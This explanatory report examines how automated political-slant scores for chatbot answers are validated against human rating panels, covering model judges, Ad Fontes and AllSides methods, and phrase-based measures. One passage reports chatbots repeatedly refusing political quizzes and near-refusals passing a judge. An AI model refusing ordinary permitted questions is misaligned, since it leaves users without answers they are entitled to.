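# Validating automated political-slant scores for chatbot answers against small panels of human raters

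## Slant scores for chatbot answers and the argument for trusting them

A political-slant score is a number that places a text between the left and right sides of a political dispute. News articles have had such scores for years. Now that many people ask chatbots political questions, researchers, auditing companies and AI developers score chatbot answers too. There are too many answers for people to read, so software does most of the scoring, and its makers often defend it by showing that its scores match those of a small group of human raters.

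Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth asked 24 language models whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition in an answer quoted in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025): "Removing the death penalty promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer left out victims' families and the question of deterrence, and the Americans who rated it saw it as left-leaning. A Google model gave a neutral answer to the same question, presenting strong arguments from both sides and noting that the states remain divided.

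Suppose a scorer, meaning any automated procedure that gives a text a slant score, rates the Alibaba answer −14 on the scale of the news-rating company Ad Fontes Media, which runs from −42 on the left to +42 on the right (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026, *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*). People can check the answer's word count by recounting the words, but they can't count its slant, so they need some other standard for deciding that −14 is right and −5 or −25 is wrong.

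### Kinds of scorer

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have already rated. It picks up the features of wording that go with left or right ratings and uses them to predict the rating of a new text.

A language model turns any text into a long list of numbers, called the text's embedding. An embedding probe calculates a slant score from that list with a simple formula, often a weighted sum, *s* = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the embedding and *s* is the score. The probe's makers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *s* comes as close as possible to ratings they already have.

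A model judge is a language model with written instructions for grading another model's answers or its own. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the judge is GPT-5 thinking, which grades answers to about 500 prompts covering 100 topics in five political framings each. A model judge can produce scores without any human ratings, while classifiers and probes first need ratings or some other left-right label.

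### Slant, error, refusal and even-handedness

Slant is the degree to which a text favours the left or the right side of a dispute, regardless of its factual accuracy. OpenAI likewise notes that one-sided framing or selective evidence can bias an answer "even when individual facts are correct". Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of 12,542 answers from four chatbots ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, scored accuracy and neutrality separately. ChatGPT had by far the fewest factual errors, with errors in about 9% of its answers compared with 43% for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company. But when ChatGPT failed the neutrality check, it leaned left about 16 times more often than right.

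The separation is harder to maintain when the facts favour one side. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, concedes in Harrison's article that readers may see a correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral.

Refusals pose a separate problem because they contain no case for either side. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. A scorer that records a refusal as zero gives it the same score as a careful account of both sides. OpenAI instead counts unjustified refusal as one of five forms of bias, which it combines into a single score between 0 and 1. A high score can come from left-leaning coverage, right-leaning coverage or a refusal to engage, so the score measures more than slant and doesn't show its direction.

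Even-handedness means treating opposing requests equally, so judging it requires comparing a pair of answers. Forum AI gave the chatbots two prompts, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT changed its view to fit each framing. If its two answers had scored +12 and −12, their average would have been zero. Grok took the right-wing position both times. A chatbot can also produce heavily slanted texts while treating the parties alike, for example by writing an equally good campaign speech for each.

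Anthropic tests its Claude models with such pairs. Its standard, quoted in Fortune (2025), is that competing views should get "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* gives the results from November 2025: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic used Claude as the judge and had GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts as a check. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges differed most over Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was close to a refusal because it sounded helpful and neutral but never took up the request.

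### What it takes for a score to be right

Ground truth is a correct value that can be known independently of anyone's judgement and used to check a measurement. Factual claims often have one. Forum AI found that Gemini had stated that premiums for Affordable Care Act health plans in Arkansas would rise by 65% to 67% in 2026, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Democrats and Republicans can both look up the approved figure.

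No such document exists for the slant of the death-penalty answer, so studies use a reference score instead, a value treated as correct when checking a scorer. It usually comes from a panel, a small group of raters who all score the same texts and are often balanced between left, centre and right. If three panellists give the answer −18, −12 and −9, the reference score is their average, −13, and the scorer's −14 is off by one point.

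Reference scores are used for both calibration and validation. Calibration means adjusting a scorer until its output matches the reference scores. Validation means gathering evidence, on texts not used for calibration, that the score measures what its makers think it measures. Developers use the words loosely. For example, OpenAI writes that it used reference responses (sample answers written to show the objectivity it wanted) to "validate" its judge's scores while it was still revising the judge's instructions, which is closer to calibration.

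Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across raters, occasions or samples. Otero and colleagues distinguish inter-rater reliability, the agreement between different analysts, from intra-rater reliability, the consistency of one analyst over time. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the stated property. The Ad Fontes chart also has a "reliability" axis, but it rates how far a reader can rely on a news source, which is unrelated to statistical reliability.

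A bathroom scale shows how a measurement can have reliability without validity. Suppose that the scale always reads two kilos heavy. Someone who weighs 70 kg steps on it three times and sees 72.0, 72.1 and 71.9. Each reading is the sum of three parts:

reading = true weight + offset + random error

The random error is small, so the readings agree closely, and averaging more of them reduces it further. The offset, a constant error that shifts every reading by the same amount in the same direction, stays at two kilos however often the person steps on the scale. A second scale that the manufacturer adjusted to match the first will also read 72.

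A constant offset does not affect comparisons between readings. If a person gains three kilos, a bathroom scale with such an offset goes from 72 to 75 and measures the gain correctly, because the offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. A slant scorer with a constant offset would likewise rank two chatbots correctly. But it would misplace the zero point, the score that counts as having no slant, and any statement that a chatbot "leans left" depends on where that point lies. The owner of a bathroom scale can find the offset by putting a 20 kg weight on it. Doing the same with a slant scorer would require a text whose slant was already known.

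### Why the scores matter

The US government has had an interest in measurements of this kind since July 2025, when President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" whose answers are not altered to suit "ideological dogmas". It names one such dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and so does not treat the left and the right symmetrically.

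The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Under its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies had until 11 March 2026 to make sure their contracts for language models require compliance. Agencies may ask a vendor for its bias-test results and methods, and the memo gives politically paired prompts as an example. It prescribes no particular test or passing score. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

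In late 2026 the order and the memo are still in force, but the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has softened its wording in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government keeps the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend its use at any time. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases the bias of a model's output, which is hard to do without some way of measuring bias. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry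 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

The Pentagon kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that treats the neutrality principles as mandatory and includes contract templates for enforcing them.

Outside government, people disagree about which way each chatbot leans, and the published tests do not settle the question. Grok is the best example. In a survey reported by Harrison, Americans of both parties rated the models from Musk's company as the second most left-leaning of eight developers' models. The Brookings researchers found that Grok had moved right on one political quiz, while the other quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal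 Bias* reports that the Post found a left lean in every chatbot it tested, including Grok. Forum AI's judges found that when Grok failed to be neutral, it leaned right four times more often than left.

OpenAI's models get equally mixed results. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts on Swedish political issues, in which GPT was mostly neutral and Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked GPT and Grok to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races and forbade them to hedge. GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect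 what people see in ChatGPT.

Some of this disagreement probably reflects real change in the chatbots, since Musk had Grok altered in July 2025 after an answer he disliked, and the testers worked with different versions. But the testers also measured different things: readers' impressions, quiz answers, model judges' grades and forced votes. Working out how much of the disagreement comes from the chatbots rather than the measurements requires asking whether the scores are valid.

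### The argument from a matching panel

Forum AI makes the usual defence. It recruited a bipartisan network of former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others, had them define a good answer, and adjusted a set of model judges until the judges reached 86% agreement with the experts' consensus. The company concludes that it can now run thousands of evaluations at "expert-level quality". Hall has suggested a similar approach, in which companies would survey small groups of users from time to time and train an AI on their responses, though he told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately.

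Applied to slant, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The average score of a politically balanced panel measures the slant of a text.
2. The scorer reproduces the panel's average.
3. The match holds for chatbot answers.
4. The errors that remain do not run in one direction.

Therefore the scorer's scores are valid measures of the slant of chatbot answers.

A little algebra shows why a match between scorer and panel is not the whole argument. Write *T* for the true slant of an answer, supposing that there is such a value, *P* for the panel's average and *M* for the scorer's output. Then

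*M* − *T* = (*P* − *T*) + (*M* − *P*).

The scorer's total error is the panel's error plus the scorer's departure from the panel. Suppose the true slant of the death-penalty answer is −10, and the panel and scorer rate it −13 and −14, as before. The total error is −4, with −3 from the panel's error and −1 from the scorer's departure. Comparing the scorer with the panel shows only the −1, so the argument relies on premise 1 for the claim that the panel's error is small.

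Premise 3 is necessary because the texts people have rated are seldom the texts someone later wants to score. A classifier trained on news articles is used to score chatbot answers, with their bullet points and hedges, and a judge tuned on this year's chatbots will be used on next year's.

Premise 4 allows for error, since no scorer matches its panel perfectly. Suppose the scores miss the true slant by about four points on a typical answer, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, and each miss is independent of the others. Over 1,000 answers, the error in the average shrinks to about 4/√1000, or 0.13 points, which is small enough to ignore when measuring a chatbot's overall slant. But if every score is also shifted one point to the left, the average will be shifted by the same amount, however many answers are scored.

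## How Ad Fontes scores news with panels and a trained model

Vanessa Otero, then a patent lawyer, drew the first Media Bias Chart in October 2016 as a hobby, to help her discuss the news with friends and family. She placed every outlet on it herself. As the chart grew popular, she founded Ad Fontes Media, and in 2019 the company began to replace her judgement with the averaged scores of politically mixed teams. It added a machine-learning model in 2023. The company's white paper, which Otero and colleagues revised in July 2026, describes the procedure from hiring the raters to checking the model against them.

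### The scale

Ad Fontes gives every article a reliability score from 0 to 64 and a bias score from −42 to +42. The bias score corresponds to slant, because factual accuracy counts towards the reliability score. Otero and colleagues call the scale's values "somewhat arbitrary" and chose them partly because they display well on a screen or poster.

The 2026 paper divides the bias scale into nine categories, with one in the middle and four on each side running outwards from "skews" through "strong" and "hyper-partisan" to "most extreme". It also says each category is 12 units wide, which can't be right, because nine such categories would cover 108 units and the scale has only 84. The width probably comes from an older edition. Otero (2021), in *Ad Fontes Media's Multi-Analyst Content Analysis White Paper*, described seven categories of 12 units, which add up to 84. The error affects which label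 a score gets. With seven categories, the −14 imagined earlier for the death-penalty answer is inside "skews left", which runs from −6 to −18. If nine categories share the scale equally, −14 is exactly on the boundary between "skews left" and "strong left".

Ad Fontes bases its outer category boundaries on the positions of current US elected officials. "Most extreme" begins beyond the positions of the most extreme officials relevant to the issue. The boundary between "strong" and "hyper-partisan" is set at the current positions of each major party's median leaders. "Skews" and "strong" split the range between the middle and that boundary.

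The scale therefore shifts when politicians change their positions. If a party's leaders adopt a policy that only its most extreme members used to support, an old editorial in favour of it now belongs closer to the middle. Otero and colleagues say that the scores describe the country's present politics, not a timeless norm. The company has also begun to phase out scores more than five years old. Outside the United States, its analysts use each country's own political spectrum, so +10 for a German newspaper and +10 for an American one represent different positions. Any true value for slant in this sense would apply only to a particular country at a particular time.

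Analysts consider three main factors when they judge bias:

- Political position covers advocacy of policies, actions or politicians.
- Language covers the words a text uses for political issues and opponents.
- Comparison covers what a text selects or omits.

The death-penalty answer would count as left-leaning on all three factors, for its support of abolition, its wording about fairness and its omissions. Omissions are hard to see in a single text, so Ad Fontes often collects articles from different outlets on the same day so that analysts can see what others reported. Analysts set a slider for each factor, enter an overall bias score and write notes citing the text. Otero and colleagues give no formula for combining the three factors into the overall score, so analysts appear to use their own judgement.

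### The analysts

Ad Fontes has trained 133 analysts, of whom 40 were active in July 2026. Applicants must live in the United States, have some education beyond high school and be willing to disclose their politics to the company. A politically balanced group of reviewers selects candidates, who then take a reading test. The company balances its panels by politics, but its analysts are highly educated. Half have a graduate degree, and about a fifth have a doctorate or are working on one. Their most common backgrounds are journalism, teaching and library work.

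The company relies heavily on analysts' own sense of political identity to class them as left, centre or right. It also uses a self-assessment on 23 topics, public quizzes such as the Political Compass, and other analysts' opinions of where each one belongs.

The 2026 paper gives no cut-offs for the self-assessment, but Otero gave them in 2021, when analysts rated themselves on 18 issues from −2 ("decidedly to the left") to +2 ("decidedly to the right"). A total more than 10 points from zero made someone left-leaning or right-leaning, a total fewer than 4 points from zero made them a centrist, and the company decided the cases in between individually. Someone moderately left on 11 issues and undecided on the other seven scored −11 and counted as left-leaning, as did someone decidedly left on all 18, who scored −36. Someone decidedly left on nine issues and decidedly right on the other nine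 scored zero and started out as a centrist. The labels were only provisional, but two panels of "one left, one centre, one right" could still differ widely in their members' views.

New analysts train for 30 to 35 hours, up from 20 to 25 in 2021. They read a guide, watch hour-long sessions on the method, practise rating and observe live panels. Their scores don't count until their "significant outlier scores are rare". They then go through a probationary period alongside two experienced analysts. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* adds that analysts receive another 40 hours of training a year. This training should make analysts more consistent, but some of their agreement comes from selection, because the company admits people to its panels only after they have learned to score much as the others do.

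Ad Fontes compares its analysts to people who grade standardised essays or judge figure skating, who also use detailed standards and training to make subjective judgements well. The comparison is a fair argument that the analysts' scores can be consistent, but a weaker argument that they are valid. A skating rulebook defines a good jump and skaters agree to compete under it, whereas newspapers and their readers have not agreed to the company's definition of slant.

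### One article, two routes

Ad Fontes does most of its rating on Zoom, in two-hour shifts with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst. For an article, each analyst reads the text and scores it alone. One of the three, acting as facilitator, then displays all the scores. If the scores are within eight points of each other on both reliability and bias, the article's score is their average. If not, the facilitator leads a discussion in which the analysts explain their scores and may revise them if the others persuade them. If the scores are still too far apart, the article goes to a second panel.

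Suppose a news article about a city council's vote to cap rents quotes three tenants and no landlords. The analysts agree closely on its reliability, so only the bias scores matter. The table shows two possible outcomes of the session.

| | Left analyst | Centre analyst | Right analyst | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | −8 | −11 | −14 | 6 | −11 |
| Discussion route, first scores | −4 | −11 | −18 | 14 | −11 |
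| Discussion route, revised scores | −9 | −11 | −16 | 7 | −12 |

On the direct route, the article gets −11 and the panel moves on. On the other route, the first scores have the same average but are too far apart to use. The right-leaning analyst points out that the article leaves out landlords, and the left-leaning analyst moves five points. The right-leaning analyst concedes that the wording is mild and moves two. The article gets −12, which doesn't show that the panel began 14 points apart. If neither had moved, a second panel would have rated the article. Otero and colleagues don't explain whether the second panel's scores replace the first panel's or are averaged with them.

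The eight-point limit is fairly strict, at about a tenth of the scale. But scores of −4, 0 and +4 also pass, even though those analysts disagree about which way the article leans. When analysts have revised their scores after a discussion, close final scores are no longer evidence that three people reached the same view separately. With podcasts and television, the discussion starts before anyone gives a score, because the facilitator pauses the recording for comments and notes.

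Otero and colleagues also do not describe any step that hides an outlet's name from the analysts. Ad Fontes Media gives each analyst a wide range of outlets to make them familiar with sources across the spectrum. That familiarity should help them notice what an outlet has left out, but it may also lead them to expect a certain slant before they start reading.

### From articles to an outlet

Panels had rated 94,600 articles and episodes by July 2026. Ad Fontes considers a website or newspaper fully rated once it has at least 15 rated articles, and a podcast or television programme once it has three rated episodes. Staff add to the sample if the scores vary widely. They choose articles by prominence, judged by position on the page, headline size or, where figures are available, the number of people reached. Their reason is that many publishers promote opinionated pieces to attract readers,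 even when most of their output is plain reporting. An outlet's score therefore describes its prominent articles and may differ from the average for everything it publishes.

The outlet's score is a weighted average of its article scores:

*S* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *s* is an article's score and *w* is its weight. Articles get extra weight if their reliability is below 24 or their bias score is more than six points from zero, and the weight grows as the scores become more extreme. The company keeps the exact weights secret.

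Suppose an outlet has 12 news articles that score 0 and three opinion columns that score −20. The plain average is −4. If each column counts three times (an invented weight), the average becomes −180/21, or about −8.6. With categories 12 units wide, the weighting alone moves the outlet from the middle to "skews left." Otero and colleagues acknowledge the effect, and say that *The New York Times* skews left and *The Wall Street Journal* skews right largely because of their opinion sections.

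They defend the extra weight mainly on grounds of reliability. An outlet that misleads its readers a third of the time is a bad outlet, they argue, and shouldn't get credit for the other two thirds. That makes sense for false or misleading articles, but they offer no similar argument for giving more weight to slanted ones. Anyone who combines hundreds of chatbot answers into one score faces the same choice. Counting every answer equally is simpler and easier to check, but a few extreme answers will barely change the score if most of the others are bland.

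### Four reasons for a score near zero

A text can score near zero on the Ad Fontes scale for at least four reasons: it argues for a centrist or "neither-side" position, it balances opposing arguments (including extreme ones), it reports facts with very little characterisation, or it has nothing to do with politics.

Four texts could therefore all score about zero: an essay in favour of keeping the death penalty only for terrorism, a debate between a fierce abolitionist and an equally fierce supporter, a list of the states that still have the death penalty, and a recipe for onion soup. Otero and colleagues acknowledge this. They avoid calling the middle category "neutral" or "unbiased" because they think all content has some bias, and they say that the middle isn't necessarily the best position.

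The reliability score can separate some of these cases, since plain factual reporting usually scores high on it while the essay and the debate might score low. But all four texts get the same bias score, so a model trained only on bias scores will learn to give them the same number, much like a scorer that records refusals as zero.

### The trained model

Ad Fontes announced its model in August 2023, after training it on more than 70,000 items that its analysts had rated. The model combines existing language-processing techniques with custom features, which are signals in the text that staff had found useful for predicting the ratings. By July 2026 it was scoring about 150,000 articles a day, more than the panels have ever rated in total. The public chart still uses only human ratings, while the model's scores go to business customers, such as advertisers choosing which articles to advertise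 beside. In *Ad Fontes Media Debuts AI Technology to Rate News Sources*, Otero said the company uses both because AI alone isn't accurate enough and human rating alone can't be scaled up enough.

Each day, staff run newly rated articles through the model and compare its scores with those of the panels. Their main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the two scores regardless of direction. If the model's scores differ from the panels' by 3, 5, 6 and 2 points on four articles, the mean absolute error is 4 points. Otero and colleagues report an error of roughly 4 points for both bias and reliability. They consider this "quite accurate" because the standard deviation between human analysts, a measure of how far their scores spread, is about three points. But the two figures measure different things, and neither shows whether the model's errors tend to go left or right.

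Testing the model on new articles validates it rather than just calibrating it, as long as staff make the comparison before adding those articles to the training data. But Otero and colleagues describe the model as predicting scores for new articles from outlets that Ad Fontes has already rated, and they don't say whether it receives the outlet's name or past scores along with the text. If it does, it could do well on many articles by predicting something close to the outlet's usual score, and a chatbot answer has no such record.

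The most important omission is a reliability coefficient, the standard statistic for how consistently raters score the same texts. Ad Fontes has all its analysts rate certain items to measure this consistency, and it tracks each analyst's average scores to find personal tendencies. But the three-point spread is the only figure for agreement that Otero and colleagues publish, and they don't say whether it describes scores from before or after discussion. They also don't report how often a panel needs to discuss an article or how often a second panel has to take over. For the model, they don't give separate error figures for left-leaning and right-leaning articles, or an average signed error, which keeps the direction of each error. Ad Fontes sells access to its data, so outside researchers may be able to work out some of this.

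### How AllSides rates the news

The news-rating company AllSides also uses politically balanced panels, but it makes a more modest claim for them. It says that there is no "accurate" measure of media bias and that its panels capture the subjective judgements of people across the political spectrum. It says its ratings reflect the average judgement of all Americans. If slant is that average judgement, a panel only has to give roughly the answer the wider public would give, and a large survey can test whether it does. Ad Fontes, by contrast, presents its scores as the result of "methodical content analysis", which it distinguishes from opinion polling.

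In a full AllSides review, six to nine people, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right, examine an outlet as a whole, including its homepage, photos and choice of stories. Each member forms a private opinion before the group discusses the outlet, and after the discussion each member rates it from −6 to +6. AllSides averages the ratings within the left, centre and right groups and then averages the three results. The panel can replace that figure only if everyone present agrees.

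AllSides does not use a formal rubric because it thinks fixed weights introduce their own biases. For example, a story might have a neutral photo that scores 0 out of 10 for bias and a wildly sensational headline that scores 8. Averaging the two would give the story a moderate bias score, but most readers would say the headline outweighs the photo. This objection applies less to Ad Fontes, whose analysts consider the separate factors but enter an overall score themselves.

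In December 2025 AllSides began using a version of the review without group discussion. Six reviewers independently rate 15 headlines and seven full articles, which staff choose at random from several days of an outlet's homepage, and the articles count for more than the headlines. AllSides (2026) first used it on *The Bulwark* and moved the outlet from "Lean Right" to "Left", with a score of −3.57. Four reviewers' average ratings were "Left", and those of the other two, one from the left and one from the centre, were "Lean Left". Their agreement is more informative than agreement after a discussion, since they couldn't persuade one another. But AllSides changed the method and the rating at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the move reflects a change in *The Bulwark*.

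AllSides also runs "blind" surveys, in which ordinary readers rate headlines and articles after staff have removed the outlet's name and branding. According to AllSides, a December 2024 survey had 761 participants and covered five outlets, including the Associated Press and Breitbart. AllSides averages the ratings within each political group before combining the averages. Otherwise, a mostly liberal group of readers could rate a left-leaning outlet as centrist because its views seem ordinary to them. Otero and colleagues object to polls about news outlets because people answer from memory and may not know the smaller ones. The blind surveys largely avoid that problem by giving people the texts, though each covers only a small sample of an outlet's work.

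The different methods don't always agree. In a 2022 AllSides survey, readers placed the BBC at "Lean Left", while AllSides itself rated it "Center" at the time. AllSides publishes a confidence level with each rating and lowers it when its methods give inconsistent results. Users can then see that there is some doubt about a rating, which an average from a single panel doesn't reveal.

### The librarians' criticism and Otero's reply

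In February 2021 two librarians, Candice Benjes-Small and Nathan Elwood, criticized the Ad Fontes chart on ACRLog, a blog for academic and research librarians. They wrote that it "promotes a false equivalency between left and right" and "lionizes a political 'center' as being without bias". They called the chart a meme and urged teachers to drop such "crutches" and teach students to evaluate sources themselves.

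Otero replied in Ad Fontes Media's *What the ACRL Blog Critique Misses About the Media Bias Chart®*. She agreed that a single image can't capture every nuance or replace teaching, and pointed to the interactive chart, which shows the individual articles behind each outlet's score. She denied that the chart treats the centre as best, writing that its middle shows what the middle of American politics is "without taking a position on what it 'should be'". By her account, the librarians also objected to the company's use of conservative analysts and linked them to the attack on the US Capitol. Otero called this nonsense and said that her right-leaning analysts had rated claims of election fraud as false or misleading, as the others had. She added that the librarians' post would count as "hyper-partisan left" on her chart.

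Otero's reply about the analysts is convincing if their ratings were as she describes. It also refutes the claim that the company equates the centre with a lack of bias, since the company rejects that view in its own documents. The charge of false equivalence is harder to dismiss. The scale places the leaders of the two parties at matching distances from zero, whatever their policies. If one party has moved much further from some fixed standard than the other, the scale will not show it. Otero can fairly respond that she never promised a fixed standard, but then a score of zero only marks a position between two parties at a given moment. The 2026 paper acknowledges the objection about false balance and answers that the chart has proved useful. In the 2021 edition, Otero wrote more bluntly that all of the company's scores "rely on an assumption" that the chart's system of categories is a valid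 way to rate the news.

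## What a slant score can be checked against when there is no answer key

Anyone who measures slant without an answer key must choose something to compare texts with, as Otero did when she assumed that her categories are a valid way to rate the news. That choice also decides which texts score zero. Researchers who study the news have used at least five kinds of reference, and several now appear in studies of chatbots.

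| Reference | What the score compares | What scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators' language | A text's phrases or citations with those in politicians' speeches | A text that matches the average legislator, or is equally close to both parties |
| Articles that politicians share | A text with articles that each party's politicians post online | An article that either party is equally likely to share |
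| Audience politics | An outlet's audience with the public | An outlet whose audience has the same party mix as the public |
| Human judgement | A text with raters' ideas of left and right | A text that raters call neutral |
| A written standard | A text with a list of rules | A text that breaks none of the rules |

### Which think tanks Congress cites

*A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) compared news outlets with members of Congress by counting how often each cited different think tanks. The members already had scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that gives higher scores to more liberal voting records. If a newspaper cited one think tank twice as often as another, the method estimated the score of a member who would cite them in the same ratio and gave the newspaper that score, so nobody had to decide whether a think tank was liberal.

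Groseclose and Milyo set the political centre at 50.1. They found that the average *New York Times* news article resembled a speech by Joe Lieberman, a Democratic senator to the left of their centrist voter. In a later critique, Nyhan (2012) notes that they placed 18 of 20 national outlets left of centre.

With only two think tanks, A and B, their model reduces to a short equation:

ln(citations of A / citations of B) = *a* + *b*·*x*

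Here *x* is the ideology score and *b* measures how strongly ideology affects the choice of think tank. The constant *a* covers every other reason to prefer A, such as a reputation for careful research. The method estimates *a* and *b* from Congress and then solves for a newspaper's *x*.

Suppose that *a* is −1 and *b* is 0.02. A newspaper that cites A twice as often as B gets a score of (0.69 + 1)/0.02, or about 85. Now suppose that reporters cite A 50% more often than legislators with the same views would, only because A returns phone calls quickly. For reporters, *a* is then about −0.59, and the newspaper's correct score is about 64. Every outlet's score is about 20 points too liberal. The ranking of outlets is still correct, but a centrist newspaper would score well to the left.

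The error could also go the other way. Nyhan (2005) reproduces a passage in which Groseclose and Milyo discuss an objection from the economists John Lott and Kevin Hassett, who found that the *Times* quoted academics in favour of gun control and gun dealers or the National Rifle Association against it. A method that counts the association but not the academics will make the newspaper look more conservative than it is.

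Legislators also have their own reasons for citing a group. The American Civil Liberties Union scored 49.8, almost exactly in the centre, because conservatives liked its opposition to a campaign-finance bill. The Republican senator Mitch McConnell accounted for more than an eighth of its citations in Congress, and without those citations its score rises to 55.9.

### Two names for one tax

Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), used phrases instead of think tanks. They searched the 2005 *Congressional Record*, the official record of debates, and found 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other, according to NBER's *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* Republicans, for example, preferred "death tax" to "estate tax" for the federal tax on what people leave when they die.

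Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied the method to chatbots. His first step gives each phrase a number for how sharply it divides the parties:

χ² = (*RD′* − *DR′*)² / [(*R* + *D*)(*R* + *R′*)(*D* + *D′*)(*R′* + *D′*)]

*R* and *D* are the number of times Republicans and Democrats use the phrase, and *R′* and *D′* are their counts for all other phrases. Suppose each party's speeches contain 10,000 two-word phrases. Republicans say "death tax" 70 times and "estate tax" 30 times, while Democrats say "death tax" 20 times and "estate tax" 80 times. "Death tax" then scores about 0.0014 and "estate tax" about 0.0011. A phrase that each party uses 50 times, such as "next week", scores zero and is excluded.

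The next step compares mixes of phrases. When Democrats name this tax, they say "estate tax" 80% of the time, and Republicans do so 30% of the time. Rozado measures how far a text's mix is from each party's with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

*P* and *Q* are the two mixes, *M* is their average, and the sums run over the phrases. Identical mixes get 0, and mixes with no phrase in common get 1. The slant score is the text's distance from the Democrats minus its distance from the Republicans, so a negative score means the text is closer to the Democrats.

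| Text | Share of "estate tax" | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer | 60% | 0.035 | 0.067 | −0.032 |
| Essay that alternates the two names | 50% | 0.073 | 0.030 | +0.043 |
| Tax guide that uses only the legal name | 100% | 0.108 | 0.493 | −0.385 |
| Democrats' own speeches | 80% | 0 | 0.191 | −0.191 |

The score is zero when a text uses "estate tax" about 56% of the time, so an essayist who alternates between "estate tax" and "death tax" to be fair scores on the Republican side. A tax guide that uses "estate tax" because it is the legal name scores twice as far left as the Democrats do. A longer list of phrases will even out these distortions only if the ordinary names for things are divided fairly evenly between the parties.

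### Rozado's chatbots and everyday English

Rozado took 1,000 phrases for each party from congressional remarks made between 2010 and 2022. To remove jargon, he kept only phrases that were also fairly common in *The New York Times*. He then had 20 chatbots write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures. All 20 used language closer to the Democrats'.

Rozado also tested two models with deliberately partisan training. LeftwingGPT scored far to the Democratic side, but RightwingGPT scored only slightly to the Republican side. Rozado suggests that LeftwingGPT may be the more slanted model, or that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "gun violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget" and "fiscal year". He calls the second explanation speculative because it is hard to establish what everyday language is.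 If it is right, the method makes all ordinary writing score as more Democratic than it is, which accounts for some of the chatbots' apparent lean.

Rozado checked the method by applying it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and comparing the results with AllSides' ratings. The correlation was 0.80, which he takes as confirmation that the method is valid. It is good evidence that the method can put outlets in roughly the right order. But adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so this check cannot detect the offset that worries him. It also reintroduces human judgement, since AllSides' ratings rely on panels and surveys.

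Legislators' vocabulary also dates quickly. To score Reddit comments, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, rebuilt the phrase list from the 2021 *Congressional Record*. The new list included "American rescue plan" and "gas prices". Their scores correlated positively but only modestly with those of seven trained classifiers. About 59% of the Reddit users scored as neutral, but they wrote only 18% of the comments. Many of them probably never used a phrase on the list, which is another reason someone can score zero without being balanced.

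### What politicians share and what readers see

In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) studied whether journalists keep their slant when they change employers. To score nine million newspaper articles, they trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on about 128,000 cases in which a politician had shared a news article on Twitter. The model learned to predict the politician's party from the article's text.

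Democrats had done 70% of the sharing, so Boxell and colleagues weighted the training data to make the two parties count equally in every month. Without the weights, the model's baseline prediction would have been that a Democrat shared the article, whatever its text. The midpoint of the scale, where either party is equally likely to share an article, therefore depends on the researchers' choice of weights.

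The model identified the right party 82% of the time on articles it had not seen (averaged over the two parties). Boxell and colleagues then compared its scores with crowd ratings of 5,673 political articles from a study by Budak and colleagues, and the rank correlation was only 0.31. Two simpler scorers trained on the same shared articles did worse. The ordinary correlation coefficient was 0.29 for the main model, 0.19 for a basic text classifier and 0.12 for a phrase-based scorer.

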